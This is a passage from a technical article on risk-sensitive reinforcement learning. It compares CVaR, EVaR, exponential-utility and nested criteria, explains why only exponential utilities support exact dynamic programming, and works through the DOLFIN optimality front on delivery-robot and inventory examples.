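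Logarithmic utility is one guide to choosing ρ, because for small bets, someone with this utility behaves like an exponential agent whose ρ equals their wealth. This is six times the value given by Howard's rule, and any real delivery company using it would again choose Fast.

### Stating α and letting ρ follow

The probability bound can also run in reverse. Instead of fixing T and asking how likely failure is, the operator fixes a probability α and asks for the highest T that the bound can guarantee. Setting the bound equal to α gives T = CE − ρ log(1/α), and each ρ yields a different T. The best of them is the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced:

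$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(R) = \sup_{\rho > 0} \Big\{ \mathrm{CE}_\rho(R) - \rho \log\frac{1}{\alpha} \Big\}$$

The operator now specifies only α, and the maximisation finds ρ. This removes the problem of units, because if the rewards grow tenfold, the best ρ does too. It also keeps the computational advantage of the exponential criterion. Marthe and colleagues cite a proof that at least one EVaR-optimal policy is also optimal for the exponential criterion at some β, so a computer can search for that policy by varying β.

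EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α because its adversary can choose from more models. EVaR is the mean under the worst model whose relative entropy is at most log(1/α). CVaR's adversary may multiply any probability by at most 1/α, so the logarithm of the factor is at most log(1/α). The relative entropy is the average of that logarithm, so it is also at most log(1/α), and every model open to CVaR's adversary is also open to EVaR's.

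At the 1 per cent level, CVaR's adversary can raise Middle's accident rate from 0.1 to 10 per cent, while the extra models let EVaR's adversary raise it to 75 per cent.

| α | CVaR, Fast | EVaR, Fast | CVaR, Middle | EVaR, Middle | Slow, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75 | −149 | 87.6 | −69 | 75 |
| 5% | 0 | −284 | 80.2 | −171 | 75 |
| 1% | −400 | −400 | 41 | −277 | 75 |

The figure of −277 corresponds to a ρ of about 61. EVaR selects Slow when α is below about 93 per cent, Middle from there to about 99 per cent, and Fast above that, whereas CVaR selects Middle for any α from 3.3 to 45 per cent. An operator who has good reasons to use CVaR at 5 per cent but switches to EVaR at the same level because it is easier to compute will get Slow instead of Middle and give up 14.5 per delivery.

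The gap between CVaR and EVaR is much smaller when returns have light tails. If the return follows a normal distribution, CVaR at the 1 per cent level is 2.67 standard deviations below the mean and EVaR is 3.03 below, with ρ about a third of a standard deviation. For the total of 1,000 Fast deliveries, CVaR at the same level is about 90,400 and EVaR about 89,500, with ρ about 670. EVaR is therefore a reasonable substitute for CVaR when the risk comes from many small sources, but not when most of it comes from a single rare crash.

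## Which risk criteria can be optimised exactly

The delivery robot has only three policies, so an operator can score each one and pick the best, but few real problems are that small. The Windy Cliff has 32 squares, four moves and 30 steps, so an agent that picks a move for every square and time step has up to $4^{960}$ policies, a number with 578 digits. A computer can still find the policy with the highest mean return almost instantly using dynamic programming. This method also works for the exponential criterion, but in its plain form it fails for nearly every other criterion, including CVaR and the chance of missing a threshold.

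### Working backwards from the last step

With one step left, the agent only has to compare the moves available in each square. With two steps left, it compares moves by their immediate reward plus the value, already calculated, of the square each move leads to. Let $V_t(x)$ be the highest mean return the agent can still collect from state $x$ at step $t$. Then $V_H(x) = 0$, and

$$V_t(x) = \max_a \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x, a)\,\big[r(x,a,x') + V_{t+1}(x')\big]$$

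This is the Bellman equation for the mean. On the Windy Cliff, solving it takes at most 30 × 32 × 4 × 32, or about 123,000, small calculations. The number is this low because once the computer has found the best move for a square at, say, step 20, it never considers the other moves again. Discarding them is safe only if the best move doesn't depend on how the agent reached the square or on what else might have happened instead.

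The exponential criterion passes this test because the exponential of a sum is a product. An agent with risk tolerance ρ minimises the average penalty $E[e^{-R/\rho}]$, and if $r$ is the next reward and $R'$ is everything after it,

$$e^{-(r+R')/\rho} = e^{-r/\rho}\, e^{-R'/\rho}$$

Let $W_t(x)$ be the lowest average penalty the agent can achieve from state $x$ onwards. Then $W_H(x) = 1$, and

$$W_t(x) = \min_a \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x, a)\, e^{-r(x,a,x')/\rho}\, W_{t+1}(x')$$

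Converting penalties back into returns gives a Bellman equation for the certainty equivalent:

$$V_t(x) = \max_a \Big\{ -\rho \log \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x, a)\, e^{-[r(x,a,x') + V_{t+1}(x')]/\rho} \Big\}$$

Marthe notes that the computational cost grows with the size of the problem exactly as it does for the mean.

Suppose the robot has two deliveries to make and ρ is 100. For the second delivery, the average penalty is 0.91 for Fast, 0.46 for Middle and 0.47 for Slow. A return of 90 from the first delivery multiplies all three penalties by 0.41, and an accident multiplies them by 54.6. Middle has the lowest penalty either way, so the computer can choose it for the second delivery without knowing how the first one went.

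### Why only the exponential works

In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent stores the whole distribution of future returns from each state, not just one number. It can then compute CVaR, or any other criterion, for each action, keep the best action and pass its distribution back to the previous step. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved that, even with the whole distribution stored, the only continuous criteria for which this recursion is guaranteed to find the best policy are the exponential family, which includes the mean as a limiting case. (A criterion is continuous if moving a little probability a short distance changes the score only a little.) Picking each action by the CVaR of its stored distribution is therefore not guaranteed to maximise the CVaR of the return.

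The proof starts from two conditions that the recursion depends on. One is independence: if one distribution scores at least as high as another, it must still do so after each is mixed, in the same proportions, with a third. The recursion depends on this because a state is usually only one of several that the agent might have reached.

Marthe shows how VaR breaks the condition. An agent in a certain state can take a sure 0.5 or an even chance of 1 or 0. The sure 0.5 is better by VaR at 25 per cent, since the gamble scores 0. But suppose the agent reaches this state only a third of the time and otherwise gets 1. From the start, the gamble yields 0 with a probability of one in six, which is below 25 per cent, so its VaR is 1. The sure option has a VaR of 0.5. The best plan therefore includes the gamble, which the recursion has already discarded.

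The translation condition says that adding the same amount to every return must not reverse a ranking. The recursion needs this because the agent can reach the same state with different rewards already collected. The chance of missing a threshold violates this condition, which is why the robot with a target of 170 for two deliveries needed a policy for the second delivery that depended on the result of the first.

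Only exponential and linear utilities satisfy both conditions. Independence and continuity together bring in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, by which the criterion must rank distributions by an expected utility, $E[f(R)]$. Now take an even chance of 0 or $h$, and let $\varphi(h)$ be the sure amount with the same utility. By the translation condition, the two must stay equal when both are shifted by any $x$:

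$$\tfrac12 f(x) + \tfrac12 f(x+h) = f\big(x + \varphi(h)\big)$$

Differentiating once with respect to $h$ and setting $h = 0$ gives $\varphi'(0) = \tfrac12$. Differentiating again gives

$$f''(x) = 4\varphi''(0)\, f'(x)$$

The ratio of $f''$ to $f'$ is thus the same at every $x$, which is true only of straight lines and exponentials. This argument assumes that $f$ is smooth, but Marthe also gives a proof that doesn't need the assumption. The translation condition is close to the Delta property of the exponential utility.

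### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem does not cover discontinuous criteria, such as the worst case and VaR. The recursion still optimises the worst case, but it cannot be relied on for VaR because VaR fails the independence condition.

The theorem is also about choosing a policy, not about scoring one that somebody has already chosen. For a fixed policy, a computer can work out the variance step by step if it tracks the mean and the mean square together. It cannot optimise the variance in the same way, because the policy with the best mean from some state onwards may not be the one with the best mean square. Stored distributions are useful for scoring too. If the agent represents each distribution by $N$ equally likely values, Marthe and colleagues bound the error in the CVaR of a fixed policy by

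$$\frac{H\Delta}{2N\alpha}$$

where Δ is the width of the range of possible returns. For 30 steps, a thousand values and α = 5 per cent, the bound is 30 per cent of the whole range, which is too loose to certify much. In their test on a chain of 70 steps, the actual error grew in the way the bound predicts but was several times smaller.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows only its current state and the time. Giving the agent more information is the standard way to optimise the other criteria.

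### A plan that changes after an accident

Suppose the operator wants the highest CVaR at 5 per cent for the total of two deliveries. The best plan uses Middle for the first delivery, then Middle again if that went well or Fast if it ended in an accident. This plan has a CVaR of 160.5, compared with 160.4 for using Middle throughout.

The gain is tiny. It arises because, after an accident, the day is among the worst 5 per cent whatever happens next. CVaR is a plain average within that group, so the robot has no further reason for caution and maximises its mean return.

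Suppose the operator recalculates after the accident, with the same criterion and the same α, for the one remaining delivery. Middle has a CVaR of 80.2 and Fast has a CVaR of 0, so the operator cancels the morning's plan and sends the robot out on Middle. The plan already covered this case, but the criterion ranks the two options differently over the rest of the day than over the whole day.

### Adding the reward so far to the state

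The remedy is to include the accumulated reward, $c$, in the state. For any utility function $f$, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V_t(x,c) = \max_a \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x,a)\, V_{t+1}\big(x',\, c + r(x,a,x')\big), \qquad V_H(x,c) = f(c)$$

The agent's only reward is the utility of its total, received at the end, so this is an ordinary problem of maximising a mean. White studied the chance of missing a target in 1993, and Wu and Lin published a method with an enlarged state in 1999. Bäuerle and Ott extended the approach to CVaR in 2011. Bäuerle and Rieder treated expected utilities in general in 2014, and the best policy depends on the past only through $c$.

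For a threshold, storing the amount still needed is often more natural. Farhi does this to maximise the probability that the return reaches a guaranteed level, and shows that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning then work with little change. His main example is a traveller who wants the best chance of arriving within a time budget. Suppose a motorway takes 15 minutes on four days in five and 40 minutes otherwise, while side streets always take 25. The traveller should take the side streets with 30 minutes left, but the motorway with 20 minutes left, because only the motorway could then be fast enough.

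The number of possible reward totals is a larger problem. A day of 50 deliveries with the robot's four possible rewards (100, 90, 75 and −400) allows 23,426 combinations. Because all four rewards are multiples of 5, there are at most 5,001 different totals, but that is still thousands of cases, compared with one for the exponential criterion. If the rewards take many irregular values, the count can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Rounding the rewards to evenly spaced values keeps the count manageable. Some problems need no extra cases. On the Windy Cliff, the total reward before the goal or a fall is always −0.01 times the number of steps taken, so an agent that knows the time already knows its total.

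Optimising CVaR also requires a search over a level τ. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns CVaR into an expected shortfall below τ, which the enlarged state can handle, but nobody knows the right τ beforehand. The computer has to solve the problem for many values of τ and keep the best result. The score can rise and fall several times as τ increases, so hill climbing can stop at a local maximum. Marthe writes that he knows of no exact algorithm that finishes in finite time, which seems too pessimistic for a finite problem. The best τ is the VaR of the best policy, which must be one of the finitely many possible totals, so trying each of them would find the optimum. There may again be too many totals to try in practice.

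*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* takes the idea further.

 

This 2025 paper combines stored distributions with an enlarged state. It gives examples of criteria other than expected utilities that this combination can optimise over a fixed number of steps. It is an open question whether the combination can optimise any such criterion when the process runs forever with discounting.

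### A shortcut for CVaR that misses the optimum

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed an addition to the state that requires less computation, a risk level between 0 and 1. Their method treats CVaR as the mean under the worst model, in which an adversary may make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely. At each step, the adversary uses part of this factor to change the probabilities of the next state and keeps the rest for later. The risk level records how much is left and, unlike the accumulated reward, always stays within a fixed range. Several research groups adopted the method.

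*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the dynamic programming decomposition of CVaR can give the wrong answer however finely the computer divides the range of risk levels. In the paper's counterexample, the agent maximises CVaR at 50 per cent and starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state 1 it can take 0 for certain, or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. In state 2 it receives 10.

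If the agent takes the sure 0, the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worse half of the outcomes consists of the loss of 50, with probability 0.2, and payments of 10, with probability 0.3, which gives a CVaR of −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error arises because the decomposition lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has set the probability of state 1. If the agent had to commit first, the adversary would do the most damage by setting this probability to 0.4 against the gamble and to 1 against the sure 0. When the adversary has to choose first, its best choice is 0.6, where both actions lead to a value of 4. The recursion also assigns the two actions equal value at that point, so the policy it returns may be the gamble, which has a true CVaR of −14.

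Hau and colleagues list several papers whose claims of optimality fail for this reason, and note that the error also affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suggest that the mistake went unnoticed because the decomposition is correct for scoring a fixed policy. A similar published decomposition of EVaR is wrong even for scoring a fixed policy, but EVaR does not really need a decomposition because a search over β is enough. Methods that store the accumulated reward are unaffected.

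Hau and colleagues prove that a decomposition by risk level does work for VaR. There the agent chooses the levels to its own advantage, so no adversary sets them after the agent has committed. Marthe's 2026 thesis accepts the counterexample and still describes finding the best CVaR policy as an open problem in general. Users of software that optimises CVaR should therefore check which quantity it adds to the state.

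### Nested criteria

Another way to restore the recursion is to change the criterion so that it fits. A static criterion, such as the CVaR of the total, judges the distribution of the whole return. A nested one applies a risk measure again at every step. With CVaR as the one-step measure,

$$V_t(x) = \max_a \; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(r(x,a,X') + V_{t+1}(X')\big)$$

where $X'$ is the random next state. The agent needs no memory of past rewards, and the computation is about as easy as for the mean.

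Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, use criteria of this kind because they are time consistent. If plans A and B give the same reward now, and a time-consistent criterion will rate A at least as high as B at the next step whatever happens in between, then it must also rate A at least as high as B now. They cite a proof that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent criterion has the nested form.

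In such a criterion, α is hard to interpret. Nested CVaR at 5 per cent values 1,000 Middle deliveries at 80,200, because it counts each delivery at the average of its own worst 5 per cent of outcomes. That equals the mean return if Middle had 20 accidents in 1,000 deliveries. Middle actually averages one accident, and the chance of 20 or more is below one in a billion billion. An operator who thinks of α as "the worst 5 per cent of cases" is therefore guarding against something far rarer than that.

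The distribution of returns alone does not determine a nested score. Suppose a return is 100 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25, and α is 50 per cent. If a single draw at the last step decides the return, the nested CVaR is 50. Now suppose a coin toss at the first step decides whether the return is a certain 100 or depends on a second toss between 100 and 0. The return distribution is the same, but the nested CVaR is 0. The second toss has a CVaR of 0, so the first toss is effectively between 100 and 0 and also has a CVaR of 0. The exponential criterion gives both processes the same score because it is a function of the return distribution, even though it also has a nested form.

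Ruszczyński and Zhang propose a one-step measure that is easier to explain. It is computed by sampling a few possible next states, taking the worst, and averaging over many such samples. With two states per sample, the measure roughly doubles the probability of any rare accident at every step. A manager can at least judge whether that allowance is sensible. However, the measure is still nested, and its overall score depends on how the process is divided into steps.

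### Should a criterion be consistent over time?

Ruszczyński and Zhang treat time consistency as fundamental. It matters in practice because people revise plans. If the operator overrules the robot after an accident, the robot ends up running a policy that nobody evaluated, and its CVaR may be worse than the original plan's. With a time-consistent criterion, the operator has no reason to overrule the plan. The robot's plan also looks bad even if nobody overrules it. It uses the most dangerous policy just after an accident, on the grounds that the day is already ruined, and the pedestrians on the second route have no reason to accept that.

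A program, however, does not reconsider its original plan unless it is programmed to. An agent whose state includes the accumulated reward can follow that plan exactly, and the operator then gets the CVaR that was calculated. Delage also points out that criteria for the whole return are easier to interpret. A regulator can compare the CVaR of a year's losses with actual records but has nothing to compare a nested score with. Some goals also apply to a whole period. For example, a fund that must meet a payment in December should act differently in November depending on how the year has gone.

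Consistency therefore seems worth requiring when people can intervene partway through, or when each step puts different people at risk. In the second case, the change of plan reflects an earlier problem, which is that the sum of the day's returns was already a poor measure of the harm. A static criterion is reasonable when the concern is a financial total and the plan will run unaltered. An operator who accepts the exponential criterion does not have to choose between consistency and a static criterion, because it provides both.

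### Discounting makes the caution fade

The exponential recursion above assumes that every reward counts in full. Much of reinforcement learning instead discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, which keeps the total finite when the process never ends. If $G$ is the discounted return from now on and $G'$ is the discounted return from the next step on, then $G = r + \gamma G'$, and

$$e^{\beta G} = e^{\beta r}\, e^{(\beta\gamma)\, G'}$$

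The next step's problem thus has the parameter βγ instead of β. After $t$ steps the parameter is $\beta\gamma^t$, or equivalently the risk tolerance has grown to $\rho/\gamma^t$. At γ = 0.99, β falls to a tenth of its original value after about 230 steps. (Marthe and colleagues print the factor as $\gamma^{-h}$ at step $h$, which would make the agent more cautious with time if a programmer copied it directly.)

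With ρ = 50 and γ = 0.99, the robot's best policy is Slow for about the first 64 deliveries, Middle until about the 192nd, and Fast after that. An operator who tested only the first few dozen deliveries would see no accidents and might conclude that the robot was safe.

This behaviour makes sense if later losses matter less, as with money when interest rates are high. An agent with a fixed ρ treats a gamble that could lose 400 as a small one if discounting reduces that loss to 40. But designers often discount only for mathematical convenience, and a pedestrian hit on the 300th delivery is hurt as badly as one hit on the first.

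Keeping the discount means computing a policy that changes with time. Bäuerle and Rieder's method does this with a continuous state, which the computer must approximate. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) work directly with the parameter sequence β, βγ, βγ², … in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Once the parameter is small enough, further changes in the policy make almost no difference, so their policies vary only for the first $N$ steps and stay fixed afterwards. They adapt three standard algorithms and derive a stopping rule that they believe is the first for this problem.

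The required $N$ grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, but it also grows with the largest possible discounted cost divided by ρ. For the robot at ρ = 100 and γ = 0.99, with costs measured as the shortfall from 100, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives an $N$ of about 51,000 for a tolerance of 0.01. The best policy last changes after about 123 deliveries. The formula's $N$ is so much larger because the formula limits the absolute error in an exponential that can be as large as $e^{500}$. Users should also check the sign of the parameter, because Zhang and colleagues label negative values risk-averse even though they minimise costs, for which positive values are the cautious ones.

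*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) instead looks for the best policy that stays the same over time. Such a policy is simpler to run and inspect, but it has to compromise, because under this criterion it is best to be cautious at the start and nearly indifferent to risk later.

The alternative is to drop the discount and use the total reward, as Howard and Matheson did when they first studied endless problems with this criterion. A designer can keep the effect of γ on the mean by assuming that the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. The expected total then equals the expected discounted return, but β no longer fades, because any reward that arrives counts in full. The robot at ρ = 100 then uses Middle for as long as it operates.

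Unlike the discounted version, this one requires checking that a policy's score is finite. If $m$ is the average penalty of one delivery, the average penalty of the whole total is finite only when $\gamma m$ is below 1. At ρ = 50, $m$ is about 30 for Fast and 3.1 for Middle, so both have infinitely bad scores and only Slow has a finite one. A small enough ρ can leave a problem with no policy that has a finite score, and the designer then has to raise ρ or limit the number of steps.

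## Computing the range of policies and choosing by their outcomes

An operator who doesn't know which risk tolerance ρ to use can have a computer find the policy that optimises the exponential criterion for each value of ρ. Marthe and colleagues call the resulting set of policies the optimality front. The operator then compares these policies on whatever matters in practice, such as the accident rate or CVaR, without having to interpret ρ.

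This is practical only if the set is small. It usually is, because most policies are not the best one at any ρ.

### Why the best policy changes only at certain values

The robot's front has three policies. Fast is best when ρ is above 345, Middle when ρ is between 95 and 345, and Slow when ρ is below 95. The values of ρ where the best policy changes, here 95 and 345, are called breakpoints. Marthe and colleagues prove that an MDP with finitely many states, actions and steps has finitely many breakpoints.

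The proof rests on the shape of the average penalty, which has one exponential term for each possible return. With β = −1/ρ, the average penalty of Fast minus that of Middle is

$$0.99\,e^{100\beta} - 0.999\,e^{90\beta} + 0.009\,e^{-400\beta}$$

A sum of $n$ such terms equals zero for at most $n-1$ values of β, so this one has at most two zeros. One is β = 0, where every policy has an average penalty of 1. The other is at ρ = 345. The ranking of Fast and Middle therefore never changes again, however cautious the agent becomes. A larger problem has finitely many pairs of policies, and each pair changes order finitely often, so the best policy can change only finitely often.

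Counting all these crossings gives a bound much larger than the actual number of breakpoints, because most of the crossings are between policies that are not the best. When Marthe and colleagues generated random one-step problems and raised the number of actions from 5 to 50, the average number of breakpoints rose only from 1.25 to 2.36.

In a problem with many steps, the agent usually changes its action in just one state at one time step at each breakpoint and keeps the rest of its policy. Marthe and colleagues prove this for randomly drawn rewards. On the Windy Cliff, an increasingly cautious agent would back away from the edge one square and one time step at a time. Marthe therefore expects the number of breakpoints there to grow in proportion to the number of states and the number of steps. Repetitive problems can have fewer breakpoints. The robot faces the same choice at every delivery,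 so it switches all of them at the same breakpoint, and the front for a day of 50 deliveries still has three policies.

The policy stays the same for all ρ below the lowest breakpoint. Marthe shows that this most cautious policy minimizes the probability of the worst possible return, then of the next worst, and so on. If Slow were unavailable, the most cautious policy would be Middle, whereas a plain worst-case rule ranks Middle and Fast equally.

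### Searching with a grid

One way to search is to solve the problem for many values of ρ. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, did this to maximise EVaR, the lower bound on CVaR that comes from the exponential criterion. If V(ρ) is the highest certainty equivalent that any policy achieves at ρ, the highest EVaR is the maximum of

$$V(\rho) - \rho \log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

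This curve is not always concave, so a standard search could stop at the wrong peak. Hau and colleagues use a grid, which they define by a rather complicated formula in β. In terms of ρ, the grid points are equally spaced:

$$\rho_{k+1} = \rho_k - \frac{\varepsilon}{\log(1/\alpha)}$$

Here ε is the error in EVaR that the user will accept. Each step down the grid reduces the subtracted term, ρ log(1/α), by exactly ε, and V never rises as ρ falls, so no ρ between two grid points can improve on the upper point by more than ε. The grid starts at ρ = $(\Delta R)^2/(8\varepsilon)$, where ΔR is the width of the range of returns, because V is within ε of the best mean at this ρ and above. It ends where the subtracted term has fallen to ε.

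This takes about $(\Delta R)^2 \log(1/\alpha)/(8\varepsilon^2)$ values of ρ. The robot's returns span 500, so keeping the error to at most 5 at α = 5 per cent takes about 3,700 values, each of which gives Fast, Middle or Slow. Hau and colleagues typically solved for only 20 to 50 values in their experiments. By the same formula, that many values guarantee only that the error is at most about 8 to 12 per cent of the range of returns.

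The experiments are still good evidence against fixing ρ in advance. Hau and colleagues compared the grid with a fixed ρ of 2, which they chose arbitrarily because they knew of no general way to match ρ to an α. They simulated 100,000 episodes of 100 steps for each of five standard test problems. The table gives the CVaR at 10 per cent.

| Problem | EVaR grid | Fixed ρ = 2 | Maximising the average |
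|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | −4.62 | −4.58 | −4.56 |
| Gambler's ruin | 7.87 | 7.64 | 5.47 |
| Inventory 1 | 76.6 | 56.0 | 52.3 |
| Inventory 2 | 195 | 182 | 193 |
| River swim | 382 | 217 | 379 |

A ρ of 2 does well on the two problems with small returns. On River swim it does far worse than ignoring risk, probably because 2 is an extremely low tolerance when returns are in the hundreds. The grid adjusts ρ to each problem, but it doesn't always find the best policy for CVaR. On Gambler's ruin, a method that remembers more than the current state did better, scoring 8.27.

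### Jumping to the next value

A grid of ρ values wastes computation because its spacing doesn't depend on how much better the best policy is than the others. If the gap is large, a small change in ρ cannot change which policy is best.

Suppose the best action has a certainty equivalent of $U_1$ at ρ, the runner-up has $U_2$, and no action can return less than $m$. Now lower the risk tolerance to ρ′. The runner-up's certainty equivalent cannot rise, because extra caution never raises one. The best action's certainty equivalent may fall towards $m$, but it stays at or above

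$$\frac{\rho'}{\rho}\,U_1 + \Big(1 - \frac{\rho'}{\rho}\Big)\,m$$

The best action keeps its place as long as this is above $U_2$, which means for every ρ′ down to

$$\rho \cdot \frac{U_2 - m}{U_1 - m}$$

Marthe and colleagues derive this bound in terms of β. At ρ = 50, Slow scores 75, Middle scores −57 and the worst return is −400, so a computer can jump to ρ = 36. At ρ = 1,000, Fast leads Middle by only about 4, so the next safe value is 992, even though the breakpoint is at 345. The jumps are short when the lead is small compared with the distance to the worst return, so the method will probably save the least computation on problems with a rare and very heavy loss.

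Solving for the point where two known policies tie is not a reliable shortcut for finding a breakpoint, because a third policy may score higher there. If we knew only that Fast is best at ρ = 1,000 and Slow at ρ = 50, we would find a tie at about 181. Both policies score 75 there, but Middle scores about 87. Marthe points out that ruling out such hidden policies would mean checking every other policy in the problem.

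The procedure that makes these jumps is called FindBreaks. Near a breakpoint, the best action's lead and the safe jump length both shrink to zero, so FindBreaks moves by a fixed minimum step until the best action changes. It could therefore miss a policy that is best only within a very narrow range. In an example with two actions, Marthe and colleagues found the breakpoint with 22 evaluations, compared with 800 for an even grid of the same precision.

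The published pseudocode has an error that programmers need to correct. For negative β, it moves by the larger of the minimum step and a multiple of β. Because that multiple is negative, the method always takes the minimum step and becomes an ordinary grid. The multiple should be of |β|. Marthe's thesis contains the same error.

### Working backwards with DOLFIN

DOLFIN, short for Distributional Optimality Front Iteration, applies FindBreaks to a whole MDP. Like ordinary dynamic programming, it starts at the last step. For each state, it runs FindBreaks on the actions' reward distributions to divide the range of β into intervals with one best action in each. DOLFIN stores each interval's best action and the distribution of its return.

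It then moves back one step and treats each interval separately. Within an interval the agent's later behaviour is already fixed, so DOLFIN computes each action's return distribution by mixing the stored distributions of the possible next states according to their probabilities and shifting the result by the immediate reward. FindBreaks then splits the interval at any new breakpoints it finds. Moving back a step can add breakpoints but never removes any. When DOLFIN reaches the first step, each interval has a complete policy and the distribution of its return.

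With these distributions, the operator can calculate the failure probability for any threshold or the CVaR at any level without solving the problem again. Marthe describes the method as a case of generalised policy improvement, an existing idea in reinforcement learning. The computer produces a set of policies using objectives that are easy to optimise, scores each one on the objective that matters and keeps the best.

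The final scoring can matter because the policy with the highest EVaR may not have the highest CVaR. On a 15-step version of the cliff problem, Marthe and colleagues report that the best policy for EVaR had a 10 per cent CVaR of −0.08, which is worse than the 0.08 of a policy that ignores risk. The best policy on the front had 0.11.

If the computer has found the whole front, the chosen policy is at least as good on the user's own criterion as a policy with the highest mean and one with the highest EVaR, because the front includes both. Its CVaR is also at least as high as the best EVaR at the same α. But there is no bound on how far it can fall short of the best possible policy.

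Marthe's thesis changes the safe jump for a whole MDP. The jump depends on the smallest value obtained by dividing each lead in the problem by a number of steps. The thesis divides by the number of steps remaining, instead of the number of the current step as in the 2025 paper. The thesis version is the one to use, because the remaining steps determine how far the later return can vary. The thesis also makes clear that the jumps do not depend on the accuracy the user asks for, whereas a grid needs more points as the permitted error shrinks.

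### The inventory experiment

Marthe and colleagues tested DOLFIN on a shop that sells one product, can hold ten units and starts empty. At each of ten steps, the shop decides how many units to order and then faces random demand, which averages five units. A sale brings in 4, each unit in stock costs 1 to keep, and an order costs 3 plus 2 per unit. One run of DOLFIN produced a front of 20 policies.

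The first measure was how often total profit fell to or below a threshold, set as a share of the highest possible mean profit. The table gives the number of these failures per million runs.

| Threshold | Policy with the highest mean | Best policy on the front | Best policy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the best mean | 111 | 12.6 | 0.63 |
| 33% | 424 | 84 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 5,730 | 3,260 | 785 |
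| 75% | 97,700 | 87,800 | 44,700 |

At the lowest threshold, the best policy on the front fails about a ninth as often as the policy that ignores risk, but 20 times as often as the optimal policy. The optimal policy accounts for the profit so far, which the policies on the front cannot do. Marthe and colleagues explain that the gap is wide here because profits vary a lot at every step. Two shops with the same stock at the same step may be very different distances from the threshold, and if so, they should order different amounts.

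On the paper's cliff problem, where nearly all of the return depends on whether the agent reaches the goal, there is no gap between the best policy on the front and the true optimum. Both fail to reach the goal 4.65 per cent of the time, compared with 4.84 per cent for the policy that ignores risk. The paper also gives the lowest possible chance of a fall on this problem as 3.72 per cent but reports 3.38 per cent for another method, so one of those two figures must be wrong.

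For a shop this small, an operator who cares only about one threshold could compute the policy that takes past profit into account, as Marthe and colleagues did for comparison. That policy may take large risks when profit is behind target, and once the target is out of reach, its objective no longer distinguishes small losses from large ones. The policies on the front avoid both problems because they don't depend on past profit, but they miss the threshold more often. The choice depends on how bad a deep loss would be.

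The gains in VaR and CVaR are much smaller.

| Policy | VaR 5% | VaR 10% | CVaR 5% | CVaR 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the front | 37 | 40 | 32.54 | 35.56 |
| Highest EVaR | 36 | 40 | 32.28 | 35.46 |
| Highest mean | 36 | 40 | 31.45 | 34.68 |
| Nested risk measure | 35 | 38 | 30.00 | 33.80 |

The best policy on the front improves CVaR at 5 per cent by about 3.5 per cent over the policy with the highest mean, but it does not improve VaR at 10 per cent. The paper gives no exact optimum for these measures, so the table does not show how much more a policy with memory could gain. A shopkeeper concerned about the worst twentieth of seasons has little reason to worry about ρ, but it matters to one concerned about a rare collapse in profit, because the choice of policy changes the probability of a collapse ninefold.

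### What the front leaves out

DOLFIN requires known transition probabilities and rewards. Marthe and colleagues leave to future work the case where an agent has to learn them. If the probabilities are wrong, the computed return distributions will be wrong too, and the operator will compare policies using wrong accident rates.

The problem must also be small. The number of calls to FindBreaks is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of steps times the number of breakpoints. The shop has 11 stock levels, ten steps and about 20 breakpoints, so it needs about 2,200 calls. If the number of breakpoints grows in proportion to the number of states, doubling the states quadruples the calls. The stored distributions also grow when rewards take many different values, and DOLFIN then has to approximate them.

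The front may omit a policy that the operator would prefer, even when the computation is exact. With a cap of 0.5 per cent on accidents, the robot can use Fast on four deliveries in nine and Middle on the rest, for a mean of about 92. The only policies on the front that meet the cap are Middle, with a mean of 89.5, and Slow. The mixture is missing because it is optimal only at ρ = 345, where Fast, Middle and any combination of them are equally good.

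Marthe's thesis defines the front so that it excludes such mixtures. It counts policies with the same return distribution as one, and drops any policy that is best only at isolated values of β. The front is then unique, which it was not under the looser definition in the 2025 paper. But an operator with a cap should also consider combinations of neighbouring policies on the front. Their accident rates and means can be calculated from those of the policies they combine.

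### What the operator would see

For the robot, the whole result fits in a short table.

| Policy | Mean return | Accident probability | CVaR at 5% | Selected when ρ is | Selected by CVaR when α is | Cost of each further accident avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 95 | 1% | 0 | above 345 | above 45% | – |
| Middle | 89.5 | 0.1% | 80.2 | 95 to 345 | 3.3% to 45% | 610 |
| Slow | 75 | 0 | 75 | below 95 | below 3.3% | 14,510 |

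The last column compares each policy with the one above it. Over 10,000 deliveries, switching from Fast to Middle gives up about 54,900 in return and prevents 90 accidents, or 610 per accident. Switching from Middle to Slow gives up another 145,100 and prevents the last ten, or 14,510 per accident. These losses are net of the roughly 500 in return that avoiding each accident saves.

The operator can choose a row without using the columns for ρ and α. Those columns are for anyone who later has to check a parameter setting. An auditor who finds ρ = 200 in the robot's configuration can look up that it corresponds to one accident in a thousand deliveries, and that any value from 95 to 345 gives the same policy.

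A front of 20 policies needs shortening before anyone chooses from it, since neighbouring policies may differ in one decision that hardly affects the results. The operator could remove policies that exceed the cap on failures, then list a few that differ noticeably in mean return or accident rate.

### An aircraft system tuned by its results

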